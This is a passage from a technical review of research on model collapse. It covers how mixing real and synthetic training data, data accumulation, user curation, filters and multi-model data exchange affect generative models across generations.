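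This resolves much of the dispute over whether accumulating data "delays" or "avoids" collapse. Random errors alone would not make an accumulation loop as bad as a replacement loop, so "delays" is misleading if it suggests that this must eventually happen. The models do still get worse, and "avoids" is misleading if it suggests otherwise. Gerstgrasser and colleagues themselves write that accumulation "significantly slows model collapse" in the autoencoders.

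They also argue that the published StyleGAN2 scores support their conclusion because they level off under accumulation. The curves are inconclusive, because a curve that grows slowly without limit also flattens. Between the fifth and tenth models, the bounded error in linear regression rises by 6%, while the unbounded blur in the kernel density estimate rises by 28%. Telling such curves apart in a noisy image score would take many more generations or many repeated runs. The language-model losses for accumulation are also inconclusive, because the reported figures stop at the fourth model.

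The two groups' measures also respond to different problems, because test loss depends on how well a model predicts real text, while the image scores depend on what a model generates. Suppose a language model perfectly fits a mixture of 25% original stories and 75% synthetic ones. It gives each original story at least a quarter of the probability that a perfect model of the originals would, so its total loss on that story is higher by at most ln 4 (1.39), or about 0.007 per token for a 200-token story. Yet three quarters of the stories it writes would resemble the synthetic ones.

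This may explain why a temperature of 0.3 had so little effect on loss under accumulation. Low-temperature stories are highly repetitive, but a model that also trains on the original stories can learn to predict both kinds. Measuring the model's output would show the effect of the low temperature. Similarly, the autoencoders could reconstruct glasses but rarely generated them.

In *A Theoretical Perspective*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the results across self-consuming loops "strikingly inconsistent" and attribute the differences to model architecture and the proportion of real to synthetic data. The experiments above also differ in how much each model trains, whether it starts from scratch and which older outputs remain in the dataset, so each experiment supports conclusions about its particular setup.

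| Experiment | Later models train on | Length of the loop | Situation it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alemohammad and colleagues, faces | All real and earlier synthetic images | At least 6 models | An archive that gains no new real data |
| Alemohammad and colleagues, digits with fresh data | New real images and the newest model's output | Until FID settled | A developer who keeps collecting real data |
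| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, stories | All real and earlier synthetic stories | 4 models with reported losses | The same archive, with a training budget that grows with it |
| Kazdan and colleagues, fixed-size samples | A random part of the archive | Up to 100 generations for the simplest models | The same archive, with a constant training budget |
| Bertrand and colleagues, photographs | All real images and the newest model's output | 20 rounds of retraining | A developer who repeatedly updates one model |

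Kazdan and colleagues think the most realistic assumption is that synthetic data from many models accumulate while people continue to add real data. Their loops neither add new real data nor filter out bad outputs, so they regard their tests as pessimistic. Kovač and colleagues did combine older posts with new human ones in their loops on social-media data, but quality still fell in many of those loops.

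### What a bounded loss leaves open about rare outputs

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* divides the process into two stages, which *Context Collapse* calls early and late collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tail of the distribution. In late collapse, its outputs become narrow and no longer resemble the original data. A bounded average loss is good evidence against late collapse but provides little evidence of whether early collapse has occurred.

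In the phrase-counting loop, accumulation can distort rare phrases much more than common ones, relative to their original frequencies. If each generation adds 100 samples to the archive, a phrase that starts at 50% eventually settles at a frequency typically about 4 percentage points away, a change of 8% relative to its original frequency. A phrase that starts at 1% typically moves by 0.8 points, or 80% of its original frequency. It cannot vanish from the archive, but it may become several times rarer. Larger batches shrink both errors, but the rare phrase's relative error remains about ten times as large as the common phrase's.

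TinyStories is a weak test of whether models lose rare content, because it was generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the language of small children. It contains few of the unusual names, technical terms and obscure facts that make up the tail of ordinary text. The reported language-model results are also average losses, without separate scores for rare words. Researchers could measure the tail directly by grouping test words by their frequency in the real data and tracking the loss on each group across generations.

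A fixed training budget makes rare examples harder to learn even when nobody deletes them. With equal batches, each original example has a 1% chance of appearing in the hundredth model's sample, so that model may not learn a fact that the archive still contains. A later developer with a larger budget, or with a record of which examples are real, could train on the archive and recover the fact. Replacing the data rules this out because the original example is no longer there.

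## How much synthetic data does harm

Most experiments so far tested only one or two mixtures of real and synthetic data, so they do not show the share of synthetic data at which harm begins. Published answers range from 0.1% to almost 100%, largely because researchers define harm differently. It can mean that the training loop diverges, so that its error grows without limit. It can mean that a model does worse than it would with an equally large dataset of real examples. It can also mean that a model does worse than it would with only the real part of its dataset, in which case the developer should have left the synthetic data out.

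A single loop can give a different answer in each case. Suppose that each generation estimates an average from 100 new real measurements and 900 synthetic ones, so that s is 0.9. The error does not diverge, because the formula v/(1 − s²) is finite. For n new real points with variance σ², it simplifies to

V = σ² / (n(1 + s))

This is the error of an average of n(1 + s) real measurements, or 190 in this case. The 900 synthetic measurements therefore improve the estimate only as much as 90 real ones would. The estimate is much less accurate than one from 1,000 real measurements. It is still more accurate than one from 100 because the synthetic data carry some information from earlier batches of real measurements.

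If the developer reuses the same 100 measurements in every generation, the synthetic data contain no information from earlier batches and add only noise. By the same kind of calculation, the estimate is as accurate as one from 68 real measurements. The developer would then do better to leave out the synthetic data, although the synthetic share is still 90%.

### Effective sample size

Alemohammad and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their simulation of a 100-dimensional bell curve. They let a fresh-data loop run until its distance from the true distribution settled, then calculated how many real points a single model would need to get equally close. This number is the loop's effective sample size. They call an amount of synthetic data admissible if it helps, meaning that the effective sample size exceeds the number of new real points per generation.

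Synthetic data always seemed to help when there was no sampling bias. With bias, a modest amount still helped, but beyond a threshold the effective sample size fell below the number of real data points. The threshold could be high when real data were scarce, but it fell as real data became more plentiful or sampling bias grew stronger, so it was not a fixed ratio.

A one-dimensional version shows why. If sampling multiplies the variance of the synthetic data by b, the fitted variance settles at

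(1 − s) / (1 − sb)

times the true variance. With b = 0.95 and equal amounts of real and synthetic data, it ends 4.8% too low, however large the samples are. An estimate from 100 real points alone typically misses the true variance by 14%, so a bias of 4.8% is a small price for less noise. With 10,000 real points the typical error is only 1.4%, and the bias does more harm than the noise it replaces.

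| New real points per generation | Most synthetic points per 100 real ones |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 240 |
| 1,000 | about 50 |
| 10,000 | about 8 |

*Amounts beyond which synthetic data make the estimated variance worse than real data alone, calculated for b = 0.95.*

The same pattern may explain why, in fine-tuning experiments by Kazdan and colleagues, synthetic examples helped when real examples were scarce but could hurt when real examples were plentiful.

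Alemohammad and colleagues also grew the whole dataset while keeping the percentage of real data fixed. Without sampling bias, the models kept improving, though more slowly than with real data alone. With biased sampling (b between 0.93 and 0.97), the improvement eventually almost stopped. In the one-dimensional formula, a dataset with 1% real data and b = 0.97 gives only 25% of the true variance, and collecting more of the same mixture does not change that.

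Two variations of the experiment support the explanation that synthetic data help by carrying information from earlier real data. Drawing the synthetic data from several earlier models instead of only the newest raised the effective sample size, with diminishing returns. Reusing one fixed set of real data lowered the effective sample size below the number of real points whenever there were more real points than the data's 100 dimensions. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether unbiased synthetic data would always help models other than bell curves, and they doubt practical generators sample without bias.

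### What the 0.1% figure means

The lowest published figure is one synthetic example per thousand, from the abstract of *Strong Model Collapse* (2025). Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues state there that even this share can lead to collapse, by which they mean that ever-larger training sets stop improving the model. The 2024 preprint gave 1% as the example. Neither number is a threshold, because the theory applies to every share of synthetic data above zero.

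The theory concerns linear regression, with one round of training on a mixture. One rule labels the real examples, and a slightly different rule labels the synthetic ones. The average squared difference between their labels is c², which measures how poor the synthetic data are. If the learner pools n examples to estimate d weights, and the labels contain noise of variance σ², the expected error in the simplest case is approximately

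σ²d/n + s²c²

The first term is the ordinary error from finite data, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The second arises because the learner settles a fraction s of the way from the true rule to the wrong one. It does not depend on n, so increasing n cannot bring the error below it.

When 0.1% of the data is synthetic, the floor is a millionth of c². For a model with 1,000 weights and with σ² and c² both equal to 1, the ordinary error stays above this floor until the dataset reaches a billion examples. When 10% of the data is synthetic, the floor is 0.01, and the ordinary error falls to that level at 100,000 examples. A tiny share of synthetic data can therefore, in principle, stop the error from falling, but only at a level that most developers would never reach with such a model.

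This result compares the mixture with an equally large real dataset, not with the mixture's real examples alone. Removing the synthetic examples leaves the learner with fewer examples but also removes the floor on its error, so it improves the model once the dataset is large enough.

Three assumptions produce the floor:

- The synthetic share stays constant as the dataset grows.
- The synthetic data do not improve, so c² stays constant too.
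- The learner gives the synthetic data a fixed influence on the result.

Giving each synthetic example a smaller but fixed weight lowers the floor without removing it. Dohmatob and colleagues found, however, that repeatedly relabelling the synthetic examples with the newest model can restore normal progress, because c² then shrinks, though this requires a large supply of identifiable real data. In their experiment with half real data, relabelling still did worse than training on the real half alone. By their formula, its error would be a third lower, so the outcome probably depends on whether each round brings new real data or reuses the old.

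### Language models and model size

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained language models on BabiStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by the Mixtral model. They generated synthetic stories with GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and varied the synthetic share of the training data from 0.1% to 100%. With even moderate amounts of synthetic data, loss fell more slowly as the number of training tokens grew. The researchers expect the loss to level off eventually, or at least to fall very slowly, but they do not report a plateau in these runs, so the 0.1% claim rests on the regression theory.

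Larger models usually suffer more when the synthetic data differ substantially from the real data, according to a theoretical analysis that uses a random projection in place of a neural network and the projection's width to represent model size. This can reverse once the model has more adjustable weights than training examples, although a larger model still does not avoid the error floor. In a small test with 500 examples, a large model performed best when the synthetic data were good, and a medium-sized one performed best when they were poor.

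Similarly, when the language models were trained only on synthetic stories, the best model size depended on the amount of data. Below about 10 billion tokens, the larger models (up to 24 layers) had lower loss. Above about 30 billion, the 12-layer model did better and overfitted less.

### The golden ratio

The floor persists because the synthetic labels contain an error that never shrinks. If their only error is the previous model's random error, a suitable weight can make synthetic data useful whatever its share of the training data. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) calculate that weight for a fresh-data loop in which the developer can tell real from synthetic data.

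Suppose each generation has n real points and n synthetic ones, and estimates an average. In units of σ²/n, the real batch has an error of 1. The synthetic batch has the previous model's error V plus its own sampling error of 1. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each in inverse proportion to its error, so the weight on the real batch is

w = (V + 1) / (V + 2)

The combined estimate then has an error of w. Once the loop has settled, this error equals the previous model's, so V = w. Substituting gives w² + w = 1, whose positive solution is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The error is 61.8% of what the new real data alone would give, the same as with 62% more real data.

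With k real points per synthetic one, the best weight for the real data is (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2. Pooling the data without weights is never optimal, and the resulting loss grows with the synthetic share.

| Synthetic points per generation | Effective sample size, pooled | Best weight on real data | Effective sample size, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 0.62 | 162 |
| 900 | 190 | 0.28 | 354 |
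| 9,900 | 199 | 0.10 | 1,046 |

*Long-run values for an estimated average with 100 new real points per generation, calculated from the formulas above.*

When the amounts of real and synthetic data are equal, golden-ratio weighting improves only slightly on simple pooling. The gains are larger when the share of synthetic data is high, but they take many generations to appear because they come from preserving information about many earlier batches.

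He and colleagues derive the same weights for the variance of a bell curve, for generalised linear models (a family that includes linear and logistic regression) and for estimating a distribution without assuming its shape. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) extends the golden ratio result to a type of regression that fits its training data exactly, again with one synthetic label for each real one. In all of that paper's settings, the best weight on the real data is at least one half. He and colleagues' formula gives a weight below one half when synthetic points outnumber real ones by more than two to one, as in the lower rows of the table.

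All these calculations assume that the developer uses new real data and then discards them. Privacy law is one reason to do this, according to He and colleagues, because the California Consumer Privacy Act lets people limit how long a company keeps their data. A developer who can keep all the real data should do so, because the error of an estimate based on all of them keeps falling with each new batch, whereas the error in a loop with a constant weight levels off. The calculations also assume unbiased sampling, so they do not show that a developer should give 38% of the weight to outputs from a typical image generator or chatbot.

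### How little real data prevents divergence

He and colleagues also find that, in the bell-curve loop, the expected error of the mean stays finite for any positive weight on new real data. The expected error of the variance diverges only if that weight is below about 1/m, where m is the number of synthetic points per generation. With 1,000 synthetic points, that threshold is 0.1%. Simple pooling, which weights every point equally, exceeds it with two real points per generation.

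This is much more lenient than the stability condition of Bertrand and colleagues, which never allows a synthetic share above one third. Meeting their condition guarantees stability, but training may also be stable without meeting it. The exact minimum for language models remains unsettled. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) point out that an earlier lower bound on the ratio of human to synthetic data can become meaningless in very high dimensions, because its distance measure suits ordinary space but not lists of probabilities. They derive a new guarantee with a more suitable measure and conclude that the required ratio differs from the one the earlier bound implied.

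### What large-scale pretraining shows

Developers mostly want to know whether adding synthetic text improves the next model. The most extensive test comes from Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, who trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered web text from Common Crawl with three kinds of synthetic text, all written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

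- web pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedia-like English
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers
- new textbook chapters, with only topics or outlines taken from the web

The main experiments used synthetic shares of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. The researchers measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English text.

Training on synthetic rewrites of web pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. But at larger data budgets, a model trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as a model trained on web text alone. Training on synthetic textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss. A mix with one third textbooks beat pure web text once the dataset exceeded about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two thirds textbooks did worse than pure web text.

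Kang and colleagues then trained about 400 further models to find the best shares. For encyclopedia-style rewrites, the best share was consistently around 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small configurations towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% at small scales and rose with scale. The finer search tested shares of 20% and 50% but nothing between them, so the 30% figure is approximate.

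In these experiments, a mixture of real and synthetic text beat an equally large dataset of real text alone. This cannot happen in the bell-curve loop, where the real data come from exactly the distribution that the model must learn and synthetic data can at best match them. Unfiltered web text is a much less perfect source, so synthetic text can improve on it. Rewriting may remove clutter, and the Mistral model had presumably learned from text that the new models never saw. A carefully filtered web corpus might have left less room for improvement.

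Common Crawl had the word frequencies closest to those of the test text, and the synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words, so the advantage does not come from a closer match in vocabulary. A larger generator did not always help. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version brought no further gain and produced worse encyclopedia-style rewrites.

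The difference between rewrites and textbooks suggests that the synthetic share alone is a poor guide to the risk. A rewritten page keeps much of the content of a real page, so a mixture that is one-third rewrites may contain much less than one-third model-made content. A textbook chapter written from a few keywords depends much more on what the generator has already learned. Kang and colleagues see signs of collapse in the results for textbooks but not for rewrites. However, they do not confirm the 0.1% or 1% figures. They describe *Strong Model Collapse* as showing collapse at 1% in GPT-2, but that experiment showed slower progress, with a plateau expected.

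### From one round to many generations

Kang and colleagues note that they studied only one round of training, so none of their models wrote training text for a successor. In a loop, a model trained on the mixture would have to do the next round of rewriting, and it might do this worse than Mistral did.

One round can still be informative if every generation changes the model in the same way. The earlier formula for a constant bias, 1/(1 − s), implies that the bias would eventually reach 1.4 times its first-round size at a synthetic share (s) of 30%, but 10 times at 90%. A harmless first round is therefore more reassuring at 30%, although the average loss can still look good while rare words or facts disappear.

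The effect on diffusion models also depends on the share of synthetic data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) ran fresh-data loops for 20 generations on points from a 10-dimensional distribution with five clusters. With 90% new real data, the distribution stayed stable. With 50%, it spread visibly but kept its structure, and with 10%, the points dispersed progressively. Loops on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing and accessories, behaved similarly.

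Khelifa and colleagues prove that an error made g generations ago contributes to the current divergence in proportion to s^(2g), where s is the synthetic share of the training data. After ten generations, about 12% of the error's original contribution remains if s is 90%, compared with about a millionth if s is 50%. The result requires the errors in each generation to be small and to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. If every generation adds an error above some minimum size, the model never converges to the real distribution, and new real data limit the damage but don't remove it.

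### Forecasting the loss of rare examples

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, test whether the results of a single round can predict what happens over many generations. Each model in their loops trains on 128 examples, of which a fixed number are new real data and the rest come from the model before it. If a rare category makes up 5% of the real data, a training set contains only about six examples of it, counting both real and synthetic ones, so chance has a large effect.

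The researchers distinguish the whole rare category from its core, meaning its most typical examples. They also add random noise to some synthetic examples before the next model trains on them. In their Fashion-MNIST study, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share in the reference data. A developer who only counted bags would have missed this loss. The noise had turned some typical bags into atypical ones and caused pictures of other items to be classified as bags.

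To forecast such losses, Zhang and colleagues calculate the probability of each possible number of rare and core examples in the next training set. They then train separate models for one generation on sets with different numbers of these examples and measure what the models produce. They chain these steps to calculate the probability that the core will shrink to less than half its proper share after six generations.

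For nine of ten types of model trained on two-dimensional data, the forecast probability differed from the observed one by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The average error was 16.4 points for the tenth, a standard version of a diffusion model called DDIM, because its response changed over successive rounds. On Fashion-MNIST, the average error was 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 for a forecast that assumed each model copied the proportions in its training data.

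Researchers can therefore use a single generation to predict later ones if they measure what the model produces after training on several mixtures, and if the effect of each mixture stays the same from round to round. Kang and colleagues measured how well their models predicted real text, not what the models produced, so their results can't support such a forecast.

In one Fashion-MNIST test, bags made up 20% of the real data. The risk of losing more than half the core was above 20% when 72 of the 128 images were new real ones, and below 20% when 112 were. With 20% as the highest tolerable risk, the largest acceptable synthetic share was therefore between 13% and 44%. That limit would change with a different risk tolerance, amount of noise or sample size.

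| Result | Question | Threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues | Does the loop return to the best model? | Guaranteed only below a synthetic share of 1/3, or less | First model already close to the best; fixed real data |
| He and colleagues, divergence | Does the expected error grow without limit? | Only if the weight on real data is below about 1/m | Bell curve; m synthetic points and new real data in each generation |
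| Alemohammad and colleagues | Is the model worse than with its real data alone? | No fixed ratio; lower with more real data or stronger sampling bias | Bell curve; new real data |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Does the model stop improving as the dataset grows? | Any fixed share above zero, with a floor of s²c² | Linear regression; one round; synthetic data that never improve |
| He and colleagues, golden ratio | Which weight on real data gives the lowest error? | 0.618 with equal amounts | Identifiable, unbiased synthetic data; old real data discarded |
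| Kang and colleagues | Is the model worse than with the same amount of web text? | Best share about 30% for rewrites, often below 5% for textbooks in small models | One round; unfiltered web text; up to 3 billion parameters |
| Khelifa and colleagues | Does the distribution drift? | Stable at 10% synthetic, moderate damage at 50%, progressive at 90% | Diffusion models; new real data; 20 generations |
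| Zhang and colleagues | Does the risk of losing over half of a rare core exceed 20%? | Between 13% and 44% synthetic in one test | 128 images per round; six rounds; added noise |

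## Loops that select outputs or involve several models

In most of the loops described so far, the next training set includes all of a model's output or a random part of it. In practice, people often choose which outputs to publish. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures per request, and the user can pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney pictures, contains only the enlarged ones. A model trained on it learns from users' choices, even though nobody scored the pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out what such a loop leads to.

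### How users' choices change the next model

Suppose that a user sees K outputs of the current model and picks one. Each output x has a reward R(x), a number that represents how much users like it. The probability of picking output k is

e^R(xₖ) / (e^R(x₁) + … + e^R(x_K))

If two outputs differ in reward by 0.1, the user picks the one with the higher reward 52.5% of the time. The next model trains only on the picked outputs, and Ferbach and colleagues assume that it reproduces the distribution of those outputs exactly.

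An output therefore becomes more common if users like it better than the outputs shown beside it. When K is very large, those competitors are an almost perfect cross-section of everything the model produces. The probability of output x then becomes

p(next) = p(x) · e^R(x) / A

where A is the average of e^R over the current model's outputs. Dividing by A makes the probabilities sum to one again.

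For example, if a style of lighting appears in 1% of pictures and raises their reward by 0.1, its odds start at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies them by e^0.1, or about 1.105. Half the pictures have the style when e^(0.1t) = 99, which takes about 46 generations, and 99% have it after 92. Random drift would leave its expected frequency at 1%. With only four candidates, the style takes about 62 generations to reach half the pictures. Selection is weaker because each picture is a quarter of the set that users compare it with.

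Chance still matters while the style is rare. If each model trains on only 100 picks, the style takes over in about 18% of loops and usually disappears early in the rest. Drift alone would make it take over in 1% of loops. With 10,000 picks per generation, it almost always survives.

After t generations, the formula has multiplied each output's original probability by e^(tR(x)) before renormalising. The same expression describes the ideal result of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to score well on a reward fitted to people's judgements, normally with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues show that t generations of selection have the same effect as this method with a penalty of strength 1/t, so the equivalent penalty weakens with every generation.

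### Where a curated loop settles

The average of e^R rises in every generation by at least

((K − 1)/K) · (variance of e^R) / (highest value of e^R)

so the loop keeps changing as long as users like some outputs better than others. Eventually the average reaches the highest value available among the first model's outputs, and the variance falls to zero. The variance need not fall at every step. In the lighting example, it grows until half the pictures have the style and shrinks after that.

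Selection changes which models reproduce themselves when trained on their own outputs. Any frequency table does so when samples are unlimited and nothing is selected, but with selection, a model does so only if all its outputs have the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the first model has some chance of producing outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs. Outputs that users like equally well keep their original proportions, so variety can survive among the favourites while everything else disappears. The end state therefore depends on the selector's criterion as well as on the starting data.

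Including real data in every training set limits the movement. Selection pushes each generation towards higher rewards and the real data pull it back, so the real distribution is no longer a fixed point. For the lighting style, with many candidates, the two effects balance at the following frequencies.

| Synthetic share | Final frequency of the style |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 7.6% |
| 95% | 48% |
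| 99% | 90% |

*Calculated for a style in 1% of real pictures with a reward advantage of 0.1.*

The steep rise begins near a synthetic share of 90.5%. At that share, the 1.105-fold gain from selection just cancels the dilution by real data. With a stronger preference, the rise would begin at a lower share. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if the synthetic share s is below 1/K, no output can become more than (1 − s)/(1 − Ks) times as common as in the real data, whatever the reward. With four candidates (K = 4) and a synthetic share of 10%, the limit is 1.5 times.

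For loops without selection, they relax the stability condition of Bertrand and colleagues. The new condition is r < α/(2Lε), where r is the ratio of synthetic to real data, and it requires Lε to be less than α. If Lε/α is 0.1, the largest synthetic share with guaranteed stability rises from 31% to 83%. The guarantee can cover any synthetic share below 100% if the best model is close enough to the real distribution.

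### Experiments with selected pictures

Ferbach and colleagues tested selection on an image generator pretrained on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures, and simulated choices based on a reward narrowed them to 2,500 for retraining. The reward was five times the probability that a picture showed an airplane, as estimated by a separate classifier with 92.4% accuracy. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to airplanes.

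In another loop, the reward was proportional to the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The class shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Three separate runs gave similar results. FID rose sharply in both loops, mostly because the classes had become unbalanced. Precision also rose, so the individual pictures did not seem to get worse. When two thirds of the training data were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

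These rewards stand in for human taste and are much stronger than the one in the lighting example. A picture that is certainly an airplane gets a reward 5 points higher than one that certainly is not, so a user choosing between them would pick the airplane 99.3% of the time. The experiments are better evidence of the direction of change than of its likely speed on the web.

### Selectors with opposing aims

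The calculation so far uses the same reward for all users. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider loops in which some selectors are hostile, for example because a competitor has hired them. With many candidates, each output's growth factor is a weighted average of the factors from the hostile selectors and the other selectors.

A minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. Suppose 80% of selectors give the lighting style an advantage of 0.1, and 20% give it a disadvantage of 1. While the style is rare, its growth factor is 0.8 × 1.105 + 0.2 × 0.368, or about 0.96, so it becomes rarer each generation.

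Wei and Zhang prove that the genuine users' average reward keeps rising if the two groups' exponentiated rewards, e^R, are positively correlated across the model's outputs. If the correlation is negative, the average may fall or oscillate. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users ranked the ten classes, with airplanes first. A reward model fitted to their choices then selected 25,000 of 50,000 generated pictures in each round. When the choices were genuine, the share of airplanes grew.

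The researchers then reversed 20% of the choices, picking the ones that would do the most damage. The average reward fell round after round, and the model came to produce mostly the classes that users liked least. Reversing 20% at random gave results that varied widely between runs. Image quality did not fall noticeably under the targeted attack, so a developer who checked only quality could have missed the attack. Adding real data brought the class shares closer to those of the original dataset but did not bring the output back in line with users' preferences, which the original dataset had never reflected.

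### How accurate a filter must be

Other selectors check whether an output is correct. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculate how accurate such a filter must be for a classifier that sorts items into two classes and learns from another model's labels. Suppose that a fraction p of the labels are wrong, and that the filter keeps a correct label with probability a and a wrong one with probability w. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p)a is greater than pw, or equivalently if

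p < a / (a + w)

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. With unlimited data, the new classifier follows the majority of the labels it receives, so it always agrees with the best possible classifier if the share of wrong labels is below the breakdown point and always disagrees if the share is above it. Without a filter, a equals w and the breakdown point is 50%. If 70% of the labels are wrong, the filter must keep correct labels at more than 2.3 times the rate of wrong ones, so a filter that makes many mistakes can still be good enough.

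Feng and colleagues tested this on a harder task, in which a transformer calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix, numbers that summarise how it stretches space. After training on 200,000 examples, the model was within 1% of the correct answer in 20% of cases. When it generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60% of cases. But the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19% of cases, so the model's own probabilities did not identify the many correct answers it had generated.

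New transformers then trained on up to 10 million of the first model's answers. Without a filter, they did worse than the first model, which is what Feng and colleagues mean by model collapse here. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. The new models matched the first at a breakdown point of about 0.65, equivalent to a filter that keeps every correct answer and rejects about 46% of the wrong ones. Because 80% of the answers were wrong, the two-class theory predicts that such a filter would need to reject about 75% of the wrong ones, so the theory is only a rough guide for this task.

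A model that writes better text is not necessarily better at selecting it. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A model trained on these scored higher than one trained on all the human summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using its probabilities to select Llama 2's summaries worked no better than selecting at random. Selecting with Llama 2's own probabilities worked better, and the resulting model outscored the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that this method favours summaries that are easy to learn, and the extra articles also gave the new model information that the original lacked.

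The best filters in these experiments had access to the correct eigenvalues or the human summaries, so they brought outside information into the loop, as real data do. Each experiment covered only one round of retraining, so it does not show whether an imperfect filter's mistakes would build up over several rounds. A simulation gives some reason for concern, because accuracy with a weak filter peaked at around 10,000 selected examples and then declined. This was probably because the filter's consistent errors mattered more once the random ones had averaged out.

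### When a filter removes the tail

A filter that compares outputs with a small reference dataset may reject good examples of anything the dataset lacks. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for organisations such as hospitals and banks, which cannot pool their records. A hospital that rarely sees a disease might discard accurate synthetic records of it because they differ from its own records.

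In another version of the bell-curve loop with accumulation, each generation keeps only the outputs closest to a fixed target. The mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even though the original data stay in the archive. The variance declines as a power law, t^(−c), where c is larger if the filter is stricter. Without selection, accumulation would preserve most of the variance.

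For example, suppose the target is the true mean and each generation keeps the half of its outputs nearest to it. The kept outputs have about a seventh of the current model's variance. With batches of equal size, the archive's variance falls to 14% of the original after ten generations and to 2% after 100. If new real data made up half of each training set instead, the variance would settle at about 54% of the original, by the earlier formula for sampling bias.

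The experimental evidence is more mixed. Qiao and colleagues ran ten rounds with diffusion models on three image datasets, adding a quarter of the generated pictures to the training pool each round. They kept the real pictures out of the pool and divided them unevenly among ten parties as reference sets.

| Selection method | CIFAR-10: FID, recall | STL-10: FID, recall | Faces: FID, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
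| Random | 106, 0.48 | 95, 0.53 | 96, 0.28 |
| Closest to the centres of clusters of generated pictures | 102, 0.40 | 89, 0.53 | 87, 0.48 |
| Closest to the average reference picture | 116, 0.35 | 111, 0.58 | 87, 0.46 |
| Best match to the variation among reference pictures | 115, 0.47 | 131, 0.55 | 92, 0.51 |
| Scores from all ten parties combined | 71, 0.58 | 65, 0.71 | 69, 0.71 |

*Results after ten rounds, from Qiao and colleagues. Lower FID and higher recall are better. STL-10 consists of photographs of animals and vehicles.*

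On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the two methods that relied on one party's skewed references had worse FID than random selection. Only one of them had clearly lower recall than random selection, and only on CIFAR-10. On faces, every filter did better than random selection. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so similar in structure that even a biased reference set captures their basic features. When they divided the references evenly among the parties, the filters reduced the decline on CIFAR-10 as well. The problem therefore seems to be unrepresentative references rather than filtering itself. The combined scores had the best FID in all three cases, and the parties could compute them without sharing their pictures.

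### The selector is outside the model

In these experiments, the selector is a simulated user, a reward model, a program that has the correct answer, or a comparison with reference data. Llama 2 came closest to selecting its own training data, but it only supplied probabilities. The researchers decided to keep the most probable summaries and applied that rule after the model had written them.

In these designs, the generator produces samples and a separate procedure selects which of them reach the next model. The lighting style can spread from 1% to 99% of pictures without any model producing it in order to influence later models. If the selection criterion changes, successive models shift in a different direction, even if the generator and its training method stay the same.

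### Models that train on one another's outputs

A developer who collects text from the web gets the output of many models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, study a group of developers who each have private data and also share a public dataset. In every generation, all their models contribute equally to a pool of synthetic data. Each developer then trains on a mixture of this pool and its initial private and public data.

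For example, suppose two developers estimate the same quantity, and their private data give 10 and 20. If half of each training set comes from the pool, the estimates settle at 12.5 and 17.5. Their average is still 15, but the gap has halved. In general, a synthetic share of s shrinks the gap to 1 − s times its original size. If 10 and 20 are independent noisy measurements of the same value, the exchange makes both models more accurate on average. But if they describe two populations that differ, the exchange hides part of the difference.

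Vu and colleagues analyse the general case for linear regression. Once developers exchange model outputs, each developer's private data begin to influence the other models, even though nobody has shared the data themselves. A model benefits most when its private dataset contains no information about some of the weights it must estimate, because other models' outputs can supply that information. In simulations with four models, small to moderate shares of synthetic data improved accuracy across the group, especially when the developers relied heavily on different private data. If the developers trained only on the pool, the variance of the estimates would grow with every generation.

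The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of the language model OPT-350m. Two specialised in separate sets of science questions and the third in school mathematics problems. A collection of books represented the public data. The loop ran for 15 generations, and each model trained on 12,500 examples per generation. The synthetic share was 0%, 50% or 100%.

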